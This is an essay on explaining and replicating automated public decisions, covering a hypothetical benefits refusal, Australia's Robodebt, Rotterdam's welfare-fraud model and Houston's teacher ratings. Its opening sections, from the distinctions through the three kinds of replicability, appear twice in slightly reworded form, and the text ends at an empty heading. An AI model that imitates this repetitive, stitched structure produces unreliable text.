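# Explainability and replicability in AI-assisted decisions that must be justified to the people they affect

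## Recalculation, explanation and justification: the basic distinctions

Public authorities and lenders use computer models to help them decide who receives a benefit, which claims to inspect and who gets a loan. Many of these decisions carry a legal duty to give reasons to the person affected, so that he or she can understand the decision and dispute it. A model is explainable if someone can describe how it produced its output, and replicable if someone can produce that output again. Both words have several senses, and a system can do well in one sense but badly in another.

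Suppose a woman applies for a hardship supplement that the law reserves for people unlikely to find work soon. A model at the benefits office estimates her chance of finding a job within six months at 71 percent. Office policy is to refuse anyone above 60 percent. An official signs the refusal, and the woman writes back to ask why.

The office could send her four different things. It could send the data it holds on her, in which she might find a job she never had. It could run the model again and report that the figure is still 71 percent, which would rule out a copying error but leave the false job record uncorrected. It could explain the figure by telling her that her short spells out of work and the training course she finished in the spring both raised the estimate. Or it could justify the refusal by setting out the statutory test, the facts in her file that bear on it, and its legal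 authority to rely on such an estimate. Only the justification would show her whether the office had the right to refuse her, and the office may be unable to give one even if its model is excellent.

### Coded rules, learned models and assisted decisions

Conventional benefits software applies written rules. A programmer turns a provision, such as an income limit, into code, and the software runs that code on every claim.

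A machine-learning model gets its rule from past cases. Developers collect old files whose outcome they know, say 50,000 former claimants and whether each found work within six months, and turn each file into a row of numbers. They choose a type of formula with adjustable weights, and the computer uses it to predict the outcomes. The computer then measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces it. After many rounds the error stops falling and the developers freeze the weights. They now have a formula that turns a new file into a number. Nobody chose how much a training course counts in that formula, because its weight was set to fit the old files as closely as possible.

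Such a formula can be short. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a toy credit model with three terms:

Score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

A rule that refuses a loan if a score exceeds a threshold is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output. A large neural network may have many millions of weights in successive layers, and a caseworker would learn nothing from reading them one by one. The usual term for this is opacity. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, traces it to secrecy (the owner won't show the model), complexity (the whole system has too many parts for any one person to understand) and the learned patterns themselves, which can be too strange for analysts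 to make sense of.

Coded rules are not always easier to follow than learned ones. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) separate hand-coded systems from "glass-box" models, whose learned logic experts can still inspect, and "black-box" models, whose logic is hard even for experts to inspect. Their glass-box example is a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can read its coefficients and see which variables raise the score. But they also point out that thousands of intersecting coded rules, or a plain regression with thousands of variables, can be too much for a person to hold in mind. A rule can also be easy to understand and still be unfair. For example, a coded rule that declines anyone continuously out of work for more than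 six months is clear, but it may exclude women on maternity leave.

Most of these systems make recommendations rather than decisions. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a decision, which changes who gets what, from a recommendation, which an official may follow or ignore. A decision is fully automated when the output takes effect without anyone's judgment, and assisted when an official considers the output and then decides. European data-protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision is fully automated. An assisted decision needs two explanations. In the hardship case, someone has to explain how the model reached 71 percent and how the official got from 71 percent to a refusal. Even a flawless explanation of the number does not establish whether the official weighed it against the file or simply signed.

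### Three meanings of replicability

Recalculation means rerunning the same model on the same data and getting the same output. Human replication means a person reaches the model's output by reasoning from the case file, in steps they can follow and check. Rebuilding means training a new model by an equally defensible procedure and seeing whether it decides the case the same way. A decision can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two, as some invented cases show.

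The office may be able to recalculate a result without being able to explain or justify it. Suppose it carefully stores its neural network and the woman's data, and gets 71 percent on every run, but no caseworker can explain how her file leads to that figure. A second team trains a network on the same records with different random starting weights. This network is equally accurate overall but puts her at 55 percent, so she would have the supplement under that network.

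A person can sometimes replicate a decision that a second run of the same program, or a different program, may not reproduce. Suppose an office uses a language model, a program that generates text and picks its words partly at random, to decide claims, and instructs it to refuse anyone who arrived in the country less than two years ago. The model refuses a man who arrived fourteen months ago, but grants his claim on a second run. Another program that performs equally well over a thousand test files also grants it. Any official with the file and the rule can still derive the refusal in two lines.

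A result can sometimes be rebuilt even when it can be neither recalculated nor explained. In this example, the supplier overwrites a network with an update and keeps no copy, so nobody can repeat the original run. Every caseworker who reads the claimant's file finds it unremarkable, yet ten new networks from ten separate teams all put him above 90 percent. The refusal is still unexplained, but it does not depend on which network the office bought.

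Of the three, rebuilding is the least familiar and I suspect the most neglected, so it is worth saying why anyone should care.

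## Recalculation, explanation and justification: the basic distinctions

Public authorities and lenders use computer models to help decide who receives a benefit, which claims an inspector should check and who gets a loan. For many of these decisions, the authority has a legal duty to give the person its reasons, so that he or she can understand the decision and dispute it. A model is explainable if someone can describe how it produced its output, and replicable if someone can obtain the same output again. Both words have several senses, and a system can do well in one sense and badly in another.

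Suppose a woman applies for a hardship supplement that the law reserves for people unlikely to find work soon. A model at the benefits office estimates that she has a 71 percent chance of finding a job within six months. Office policy is to refuse anyone above 60 percent. An official signs the refusal, and she writes back to ask why.

The office could send her four different things. It could send the data it holds on her, where she might find a job listed that she never had. It could run the model again and report that the figure is still 71 percent, which would rule out a copying error but would not correct the record of the job. It could explain the figure by saying that her short spells out of work and the training course she finished in the spring both raised the estimate. Or it could justify the refusal by setting out the statutory test, the facts in her file that bear on it, and its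 legal authority to rely on such an estimate. She needs the justification to learn whether the office had the right to refuse her, and the office may not have one even if its model is excellent.

### Coded rules, learned models and assisted decisions

Conventional benefits software applies rules that people wrote. A programmer turns a provision, such as an income limit, into code, and the software applies that provision to every claim.

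A machine-learning model gets its rule from past cases. Developers collect old files whose outcomes they know, for example those of 50,000 former claimants, with a record of whether each found work within six months. They turn every file into a row of numbers, choose a type of formula with adjustable weights, and let the computer guess the outcomes. The computer measures how far off the guesses are and shifts the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error. After many rounds the error stops falling, and the developers freeze the weights. The finished formula turns a new file into a number. The weight it gives to a training course, for example, is whatever fitted the old files best, not a value that anyone chose.

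Such a formula can be short. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a toy credit model with three terms:

Score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

If a bank refuses a loan whenever a score exceeds a threshold, it is using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output. A large neural network may have many millions of weights in successive layers, and a caseworker would learn nothing from reading them one by one. This is usually called opacity. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, attributes it to secrecy (the owner won't show the model), complexity (the whole system has too many parts for any one person to follow) and the learned patterns themselves, which even expert analysts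 may be unable to understand.

Whether a rule is coded or learned does not determine how easy it is to follow. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between hand-coded systems, "glass-box" models, whose learned logic experts can inspect, and "black-box" models, whose logic is hard even for experts to inspect. Their glass-box example is a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can read its coefficients and see which variables raise the score. But they also point out that thousands of intersecting coded rules, or a plain regression with thousands of variables, can be too much for a person to hold in mind. A rule can also be easy to understand but unfair. For example, a coded rule that declines anyone continuously out of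 work for more than six months is clear, but it may shut out women on maternity leave.

Strictly speaking, most of these systems make recommendations rather than decisions. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a decision, which changes who gets what, from a recommendation, which an official may follow or ignore. A decision is fully automated when the output takes effect without anyone's judgment, and assisted when an official considers the output and then decides. The distinction matters legally because European data-protection law attaches certain rights only to full automation. It also means that an assisted decision needs two explanations. In the hardship case, someone has to explain how the model reached 71 percent and how the official got from 71 percent to a refusal. Even a perfect explanation of the number does not show whether the official weighed it against the file or simply signed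 the refusal.

### Three meanings of replicability

Recalculation means running the same model on the same data again and getting the same output. Human replication means that a person reaches the model's output by reasoning from the case file, in steps they can follow and check. Rebuilding means training a new model by an equally defensible procedure and seeing whether it decides the case the same way. A decision can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two, as some hypothetical examples show.

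A result can be recalculated without being explained or justified. Suppose the office stores its neural network and the woman's data carefully and gets 71 percent on every run, but no caseworker can explain how her file leads to that figure. A second team trains another network on the same records with different random starting weights. It is equally accurate overall, but it gives her 55 percent, which would have qualified her for the supplement.

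Sometimes a person can replicate a decision that neither a second run nor a rival program reproduces. Suppose the office gives its files to a language model, a program that generates text and picks its words partly at random, and instructs it to refuse anyone who arrived in the country less than two years ago. The model refuses a man who arrived fourteen months ago, but on a second run it grants his claim. A rival program that does equally well on a thousand test files also happens to grant it. Yet any official with the file and the rule can reach the refusal in two lines of reasoning.

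Some results can be rebuilt but neither recalculated nor explained. Suppose a supplier overwrites a network with an update and keeps no copy, so nobody can repeat the original run. Every caseworker who reads the claimant's file finds it unremarkable. But ten new networks, built by ten separate teams, all score him above 90 percent. The refusal is still unexplained, but it does not depend on which network the office happened to buy.

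Rebuilding is probably the least familiar of these tests. It matters because of predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different outputs. Lazar wants explanations to reveal whether engineers chose arbitrarily among several roughly equal models with very different effects on particular people. If they did, the woman at 71 percent lost her supplement partly because of a choice that had nothing to do with her. Reproducing her score to the last decimal shows only that the authority keeps good records.

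### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how an output was produced. A justification gives reasons of fact and law, or of stated policy, that make the decision acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a refused loan. The bank explains that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. The applicant may believe this and still want to know who set that level and why. The bank starts to justify the refusal when it adds that its credit policy is meant to keep people from taking on debts they cannot afford, that the threshold comes from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that it will reconsider borderline applicants who send updated income data.

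A justification can mislead because it need not report what actually happened. The same paper describes a hypothetical company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, which is a respectable reason but may be cover for excluding poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. In philosophical terms, the company has offered a normative reason, one that counts in favour of the practice, and withheld its motivating reason, the one it acted on. Only an explanation would reveal the motivating reason.

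Accounts differ on what makes a justification succeed. Tajouri and colleagues hold that it succeeds when the recipient can endorse the reasons through deliberation, even though the outcome goes against him or her. They find that French university admissions fall short of this standard, because the designers of the national platform point to its compliance with the law while rejected applicants complain that good students deserve the place they asked for. This account explains persuasively why people stay angry, but it seems the wrong standard for a benefits office, since a claimant can reject a lawful refusal and can also accept an unlawful one because the letter sounded authoritative.

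Lazar thinks an authority needs more than justification, even if its decisions are good. What he calls mere justification shows that an outcome was permissible, but people subject to power also need to know how the authority reached the outcome and whether it had the right to decide. When a decision is unjustified, an explanation exposes that. Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that trials can verify a treatment, and that doctor and patient usually want the same thing. When a court detains a defendant on a prediction of rearrest, the two don't usually want the same thing, and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if free. This argument is convincing for detention. It is weaker for the hardship supplement, where the office can wait six months and count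 who found work, so there it has to rely on the office and the claimant wanting different things.

### What the duty to give reasons is for

Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires authorities to give the people affected reasons for consequential decisions. The most direct purpose is to let those people understand and challenge the decision. A claimant who learns that she was refused because of her employment history can prove that it lists a job she never held, but she would not know to do so if she learned only that she scored 71 percent.

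Reasons also allow a court to review the decision. To determine whether the office applied the correct legal test to the correct facts, a judge needs a statement of both, which a score does not provide. Finally, the duty to give reasons disciplines the decision-maker, even if nobody reads the letter. An official who must write down the grounds for a decision has to have some, and weak grounds tend to look weak in writing. An account written only after a complaint may help the claimant and the judge, but it comes too late to affect how the official made the decision.

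Lazar argues that explaining an institution's decision does not require access to anyone's private thoughts. Officials can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they put forward, whether they treated like cases alike and who authorised them to decide. This is his reply to the sceptic who says that human officials are no better than AI systems, since people often decide first and rationalise later. He adds that officials owe this explanation to the political community as well as to the claimant, because the community authorises them to govern.

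### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was an automated system, without machine learning, for recovering social security payments that the government believed it had overpaid. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and lived on benefits until June. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported none, which creates an apparent overpayment. The calculation was easy to repeat and explain, but using it to claim debts was unlawful. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government admitted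 that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. It had asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and recovered some A$751 million. The court approved a further A$548.5 million settlement in June 2026, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Lazar concludes that an explanation of the scheme's decisions "showed that it applied rules it had no business applying". The explanation was available, and it revealed that the decisions had no justification. But the claim that "anyone could explain it" needs qualifying. The Federal Court of Australia observed that many recipients were marginalised or vulnerable and ill-equipped to understand or challenge the debts, and the scheme in effect left them to prove that they owed nothing, as the legal magazine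 LSJ reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended plain-language accounts of automated decisions, a clear path to review, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether the government would need to change the law to carry it out lawfully. This last recommendation addresses the scheme's underlying fault, and it applies whether or not a policy uses computers.

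There are four things to find out about any decision that relies on a model. The first is who could recalculate the output: the authority, its supplier, the person affected, a court, or nobody. The second is who could follow the reasoning from the file to the result. The third is what the authority explained: the system in general, this person's score, or what the official did with the score. The fourth is what the authority justified with reasons of fact and law that someone else could test.

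## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score: why a caseworker cannot reason through it

Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model scored every recipient between 0 and 1, and officials investigated those with the highest scores, usually 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Anyone with the model file can recalculate a score in moments, but no caseworker could work it out by reasoning from the recipient's records.

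The city used the score to select people for a re-examination, not to set their benefits. According to the Municipality of Rotterdam, a re-examination checks that payments are lawful and whether the recipient needs other support. The city also picked people at random and through themed checks, for example of all men in one postcode. Some people had to send in bank statements, while others had a home visit. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes investigators going through a mother's laundry, counting the toothbrushes and asking her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* adds that from 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores, and that hundreds lost their benefits.

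In December 2021 a Mrs Ceylan spoke to a council committee about such visits. She asked that citizens get complete insight into the data the city holds on them, and wondered what officials were doing with it digitally, according to *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's (2026) dissertation on Rotterdam's welfare department. By then the city was phasing out the model. It told its council that it last used the model in 2021, but its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the end date.

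### How the model became public

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, worked with WIRED to obtain the model under freedom-of-information law. The reporters contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam shared its code. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes nearly two years of requests and negotiation. Rotterdam first released the model's training code, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, the city's own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, when court action was possible, it agreed to hand over the trained model.

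The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But it had mistakenly left real records in the web file behind the charts. The records had no names and covered 12,707 people the city had investigated. The journalists kept them for their tests and decided to delete them after publication.

This makes Rotterdam an unusually good case for studying the opacity that remains without secrecy. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell named secrecy, technical illiteracy and the complexity of learned models as sources of opacity. Rotterdam gave up most of its secrecy, which a private vendor with a formula to protect might never do. The journalists could read code, and academic reviewers checked their methods. So neither secrecy nor illiteracy explains why the score remained so hard to follow.

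### How boosted trees produce a score

The model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about a person's record. Each answer determines which question comes next, and the last answer leads to a leaf, an end point with a number.

Training starts with the same guess for everyone, and 0.5 would be natural because about half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule. The program compares this guess with what the investigators found, which gives an error of +0.5 for each person who broke a rule and −0.5 for each person who did not. It then builds a tree from the questions that best separate the positive errors from the negative ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who are under 35 and share a home had broken a rule. The guess was too low for that group by 0.1 on average, so the program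 attaches a positive number to their leaf. It adds this tree to the starting guess, works out the errors that remain, and builds a second tree to predict those. Rotterdam's model has 500 trees, each correcting the sum of the trees before it.

To score a new person, the computer finds that person's leaf in every tree, adds up the numbers and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A common formula for doing so is

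Score = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

which turns a total of zero into 0.5 and a positive total into something higher.

Three invented trees are enough to show what this does to explanations.

- Tree 1 starts with whether the person is under 35. For the young, sharing a home gives +0.30 and living alone +0.10. For everyone else, sharing gives −0.20 and living alone 0.
- Tree 2 starts with whether the person emailed the office more than five times last year. If so, the value is +0.15. If not, sharing a home gives +0.05 and living alone −0.05.
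- Tree 3 starts with whether the person shares a home. For those who do, money problems lasting over 60 days give +0.20, and otherwise the value is −0.10. For those who live alone, less than two years at the address gives +0.10, and otherwise the value is −0.05.

Marta is 28, sent two emails and has had money problems for 200 days. Joost is 52, sent eight emails and has no money problems. Both moved to their present address a year ago. The table lists two scores for each of them, one if they share the home and one if they live there alone.

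| | Marta, sharing | Marta, alone | Joost, sharing | Joost, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Tree 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Tree 3 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | +0.55 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| Score | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Sharing a home raises Marta's score from 0.54 to 0.63 and lowers Joost's from 0.56 to 0.46. If either asks whether having a flatmate counts against people, the only correct answer is that it depends on their age, money problems, emails and how long they have lived there.

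The leaf values are also hard to interpret one at a time. Joost's eight emails add 0.15 in Tree 2 because people who sent many emails broke the rules more often than Tree 1 had predicted, not necessarily more often than other people. With a different first tree, the number might have been smaller or negative.

WIRED gives gender as an example of the same effect in the real model. Men and women can go down separate branches that use different facts about them, so being male raises some people's scores and lowers others'.

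### Five hundred trees and the limits of following along

With three trees, a caseworker could still roughly follow the model and explain that sharing a home counts against people who are young or short of money. The real model has 315 inputs and 500 trees. Braun and colleagues found up to nine questions in each tree, or as many as 4,500 in total.

The web page *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, by the programmer who built a public interface to the model, traces a path through one tree. The hypothetical person on it had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days, and has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". After some further questions, the path ends at a leaf worth 0.0066. The interface can also print the whole route through all the trees as text. One printout lists more than 150 conditions, each introduced by "because", and ends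 with a score of 0.6661. Among the conditions are that the person is between 47.5 and 64.5 years old, that a social worker has written more than 170.5 words about them, and that the office has sent them more than 11.5 emails. The printout is a very thorough record of the conditions the person met, but it doesn't show which of them raised the score, which lowered it, or why any of them matters.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. He adds that this test may come in two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction, because a decision tree can be enormous while the path any one person takes through it is short.

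At twenty seconds a tree, an official with a printout of Rotterdam's model and a calculator could score one person in under three hours, which is less work than one might expect. The official would look up 500 numbers and add them together. This would only be recalculation by hand, because none of the additions is a step in an argument about whether the person has broken a rule. Human replication requires such steps, and to find them the official would need to understand the model as a whole, but it is too large for that.

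The test is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to a range of models and limits the depth of ordinary decision trees so that they pass. Each of Rotterdam's trees is shallow enough to pass on its own, but the sum of them fails. Rystrøm and colleagues similarly class a single decision tree as a glass-box model and a random forest, which also combines many trees, as a black box.

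Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call rules inscrutable when they are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can usefully inspect them. They name four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can understand a model. A linear model responds at a constant rate, as in the toy credit formula, where each extra unit of income lowers the score by 0.2. A monotonic model always responds in the same direction as an input rises. A continuous model has no sudden jumps. Dimensionality is the number of variables, and people struggle to picture more than three. Rotterdam's model is hard to understand on all four counts. The effect of a fact varies in size and direction from person to person, there are 315 variables, and because trees split at exact cut-offs, one more day at the same address can move someone to a different leaf.

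Another of Lipton's tests, decomposability, requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. Some of Rotterdam's inputs fail this test. The model uses a numerical code for a person's language, and half the people in the data have the code 0. When the journalists asked what 0 meant, the city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city did not know.

### Correlations that are not reasons

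Making the model smaller would not have solved everything. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones, whose statistical relationships people can see but can't make sense of. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers use a simple but mystifying rule to choose which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast.

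Rotterdam's inputs include how often someone has emailed the city, whether they play sports and how long their last relationship lasted. If the city replaced its 500 decision trees with a short scorecard that added a point for every email, a welfare recipient could check the total in her head. But if she asked what emails have to do with fraud, the city could answer only that, among people it had investigated before, those who emailed more had broken the rules more often. That would be true of other people, but it would not help her argue her own case.

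WIRED counted 54 inputs, 17 percent of the total, that came from caseworkers' opinions on such things as a person's ability to convince and influence others. Caseworkers could also enter general comments, and the software turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual omitted both this rule and the fact that their notes went into a fraud score. Braun and colleagues noticed that people with weak Dutch were less likely to receive comments in fields such as attitude, and that for one test profile the missing comments raised the score slightly. Even a caseworker who knew the claimant well could not have guessed that leaving a field empty might count against the claimant.

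Common sense can make a bad correlation seem plausible. Youth raised scores more than anything else in the journalists' tests, and most people could invent a reason why young claimants might cheat more. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, too few to support any conclusion about them, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Selbst and Barocas warn that the causal stories people find satisfying may be wrong.

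Even a sound explanation for a correlation can fail to justify how an authority uses it. Rotterdam says that many breaches stem from a rule that recipients must immediately report small changes in their finances or living situation. Many recipients do not understand the reporting process, and people with poor Dutch would understandably get it wrong more often. The training data put their honest mistakes in the same category as deliberate fraud. So a correlation between weak Dutch and breaches would make sense, but it would be a better argument for clearer letters than for sending investigators to people's homes.

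Interpretable models, such as the one Amsterdam later built, therefore resolve only part of the complaint. They can remove the complexity, but the authority still has to defend each factor. Methods that explain a complex model's output after the fact also leave that task to the authority, since they can at most identify the factors that mattered.

### Who scored high

To find out what raised the scores, Braun and colleagues ran the model on altered copies of the training data. To test gender, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, and left all else unchanged. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10 percent of scores, as the city did.

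| Change made to everyone in the data | Likelihood of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | about 2.2 times as high |
| Language requirement not passed, instead of passed 720 days ago | more than 1.5 times as high |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as high |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | more than 5 times as high |

Comparing real groups gives different results from changing one fact at a time. In the unaltered data, parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the team changed everyone's record to show one child, the share of people above the high-risk line was only 1.09 times its normal level, so most of the gap came from other things that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score, by contrast, was only 0.01 above men's in the real data but almost 0.02 above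 when gender was the only difference. A caseworker who compared the scores of the women and men in her caseload would therefore have underestimated the effect of gender.

WIRED translated some of this into places on the city's list, starting with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk and everyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. Changing his gender to female raises the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent break-up after a long relationship and trouble paying bills raises it to 28,717. A second profile, of an Arabic-speaking migrant who shares a flat in a largely migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubts he will find work, ranks 28,746th. These ranks are estimates, because the team had to simulate the 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city supplied. The effect of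 each change also depends on the rest of the profile, so for someone with a different record, the same change in gender could raise the rank by more or less than 4,542 places, or lower it.

The tests could not establish whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city declined to release the outcomes of individual investigations. The training records were also a poor match for the city, since about half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with roughly 21 percent of those Rotterdam checked at random. The results apply to the version the city ran in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and only 70 percent of the inputs were the same as in the 2017–2018 version. Someone investigated in 2018 who wanted to recalculate her score would need the model file from that year.

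According to the city's documents, the model was 50 percent better than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of flagged people who had broken a rule, the model found about 32 rule-breakers in every 100 people flagged, compared with 21 under random selection. That is a real improvement, but it still leaves 68 people investigated despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

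### What the city said and did

Rotterdam had warnings about its algorithms before the journalists arrived. The city's audit office published a very critical report on them in 2021, according to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article in the trade publication Gemeente.nu. That year a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted that neither the algorithm's inputs nor its outputs were biased. The model's code included a test for whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scorers. De Rotte said the city never ran that code but ran similar tests and found such imbalances.

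The city changed the model's inputs four times before it gave up on the model. It told Braun and colleagues that their findings matched its own, that such a model could never be entirely free from bias, and that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city deserves some credit for its openness, since no other agency had released as much. It promised a successor that would be easy to explain, but the Municipality of Rotterdam told its council that it had paused development of that model too by the summer of 2023.

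### Officials also follow hunches

An experienced fraud investigator may sense that something is wrong with a file long before she can say what. Lipton points out that humans have none of the forms of transparency he defines. Nobody can trace the steps in an official's brain. Human judgment may also be less accurate. Selbst and Barocas quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which people predicted worse than a formula even when they knew the formula's answer and could overrule it. Governments built such systems partly in the hope of escaping officials' biases. Kersing writes that supporters of data-driven government in the Netherlands saw data as an objective source of knowledge that would remove the blind spots of individual judgment.

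An authority that rejects a model only because nobody can follow its inner workings would have to reject its own staff for the same reason. In one respect, the model is easier to examine than an investigator. The journalists had it assess 12,707 people as men and then again as women, which an investigator could not do without remembering the first round. They found a gender effect that no interview with an official would have revealed.

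It does not establish that a score can stand in for an official's judgment when somebody asks for reasons. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, uses a definition of accountability under which someone must explain and justify their conduct, answer questions about it and possibly face consequences. An official can do all of this even if the decision began as a hunch. If she says that the bank statements show unexplained deposits, the recipient can produce the receipts. The recipient with the score of 0.6661 could agree that every condition on the printout is true and still have nothing to argue with. This assumes that the official has to give reasons. Where a city lets its investigators pick files without recording their reasons, their hunches are no easier to challenge than the score.

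Rotterdam's model still relied on hunches. Fifty-four of its inputs were based on caseworkers' impressions. Hunches also partly determined who had been investigated in the past, since the training data included people picked after anonymous tips and in themed checks. Anyone who prefers the score because officials are biased has to account for the officials' judgments that went into it.

The city also picked some people at random. It could tell them in one sentence that it checks some files by lot and that everyone on the list had the same chance of being picked. This fully explains their selection and goes a long way towards justifying it. The city could not give an equally short and complete explanation to the people whom the model ranked highest.

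## Houston's teacher ratings: scores that could not be recalculated

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with a score that neither they nor the district could recalculate, whereas anyone with Rotterdam's model file could recalculate a welfare recipient's score. A private software company, SAS, computed the Houston scores from pupils' test results and kept the program secret. Between 2011 and 2015, a teacher could lose her job because of a low score. The teachers' union sued in 2014, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled that its main complaint could go to trial.

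### How pupils' test results became a rating

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress on standardised tests. The Houston Independent School District (ISD) licensed its scores from SAS, whose system is called the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). Houston ISD's staff guide, *Understanding Value-Added Analysis* (2012), outlines the method, and a white paper by SAS gives the general equations.

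Tests differ in their scales, so SAS first converts each result into a position among all the pupils in the state who took that test. In its worked example, 43.5 percent of pupils scored below 425 and another 3.4 percent scored exactly 425. Half of the pupils on 425 count as below it, which gives that score a percentile rank of 45.2. On a bell curve, this is 0.121 standard deviations below the middle (a standard deviation is a measure of spread). SAS then rescales the result so that the average pupil gets 50:

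Converted score = 50 + 21.063 × (−0.121) = 47.45

A pupil who scores 47.45 again the next year has kept her place in the state, which SAS counts as a normal year's growth, or a gain of zero.

Missing test results make a class's average gain harder to calculate. SAS gives an example of ten pupils who gained 5.80 points on average, then removes two pupils' earlier results and two others' later ones. The six pupils who still have both results gained 3.97 on average. Averaging all the remaining results for each year and subtracting gives a gain of 9.57. SAS's method uses the correlation between the two years to estimate what both averages would have been with nothing missing, and gives 5.8. A teacher with a calculator and all her own pupils' results could therefore easily get a different answer from SAS.

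The model also has to separate one teacher's influence from another's. It treats a pupil's score as a sum:

Score = average for the subject, grade and year + effects of all the pupil's teachers so far + unexplained remainder

In the white paper's example, Tommy has teacher A in third grade, teacher C in fourth and teacher E in fifth, so his fifth-grade maths score contains the effects of all three. If two teachers share a class, each teacher's effect counts in proportion to their share of the teaching, for example 80 percent and 20 percent. The software estimates the teacher effects that best fit all the pupils' scores from all years at once.

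Small classes produce erratic averages, so SAS pulls every estimate towards zero, the value for an average teacher. A simplified version of the formula is

Estimated effect = raw effect × n / (n + k)

where n is the number of pupils, and k grows with the amount that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the teacher. If k is 16 and two classes both fall 6 points short, a teacher with 48 pupils gets −4.5 and a teacher with 8 pupils gets −2.

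The last step divides the teacher's difference from the average by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The result, called the Teacher Gain Index, determined the rating.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

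A teacher whose pupils fall 4 points behind gets an index of −2.67 if the standard error is 1.5, which puts her in the lowest category. If the standard error is 4, the same shortfall gives an index of −1, which counts as no detectable difference. Both standard errors are within the range of 1 to 4 that Houston ISD reported in *EVAAS Value-Added System* (2014), a web page defending the scores.

### How the district used the scores

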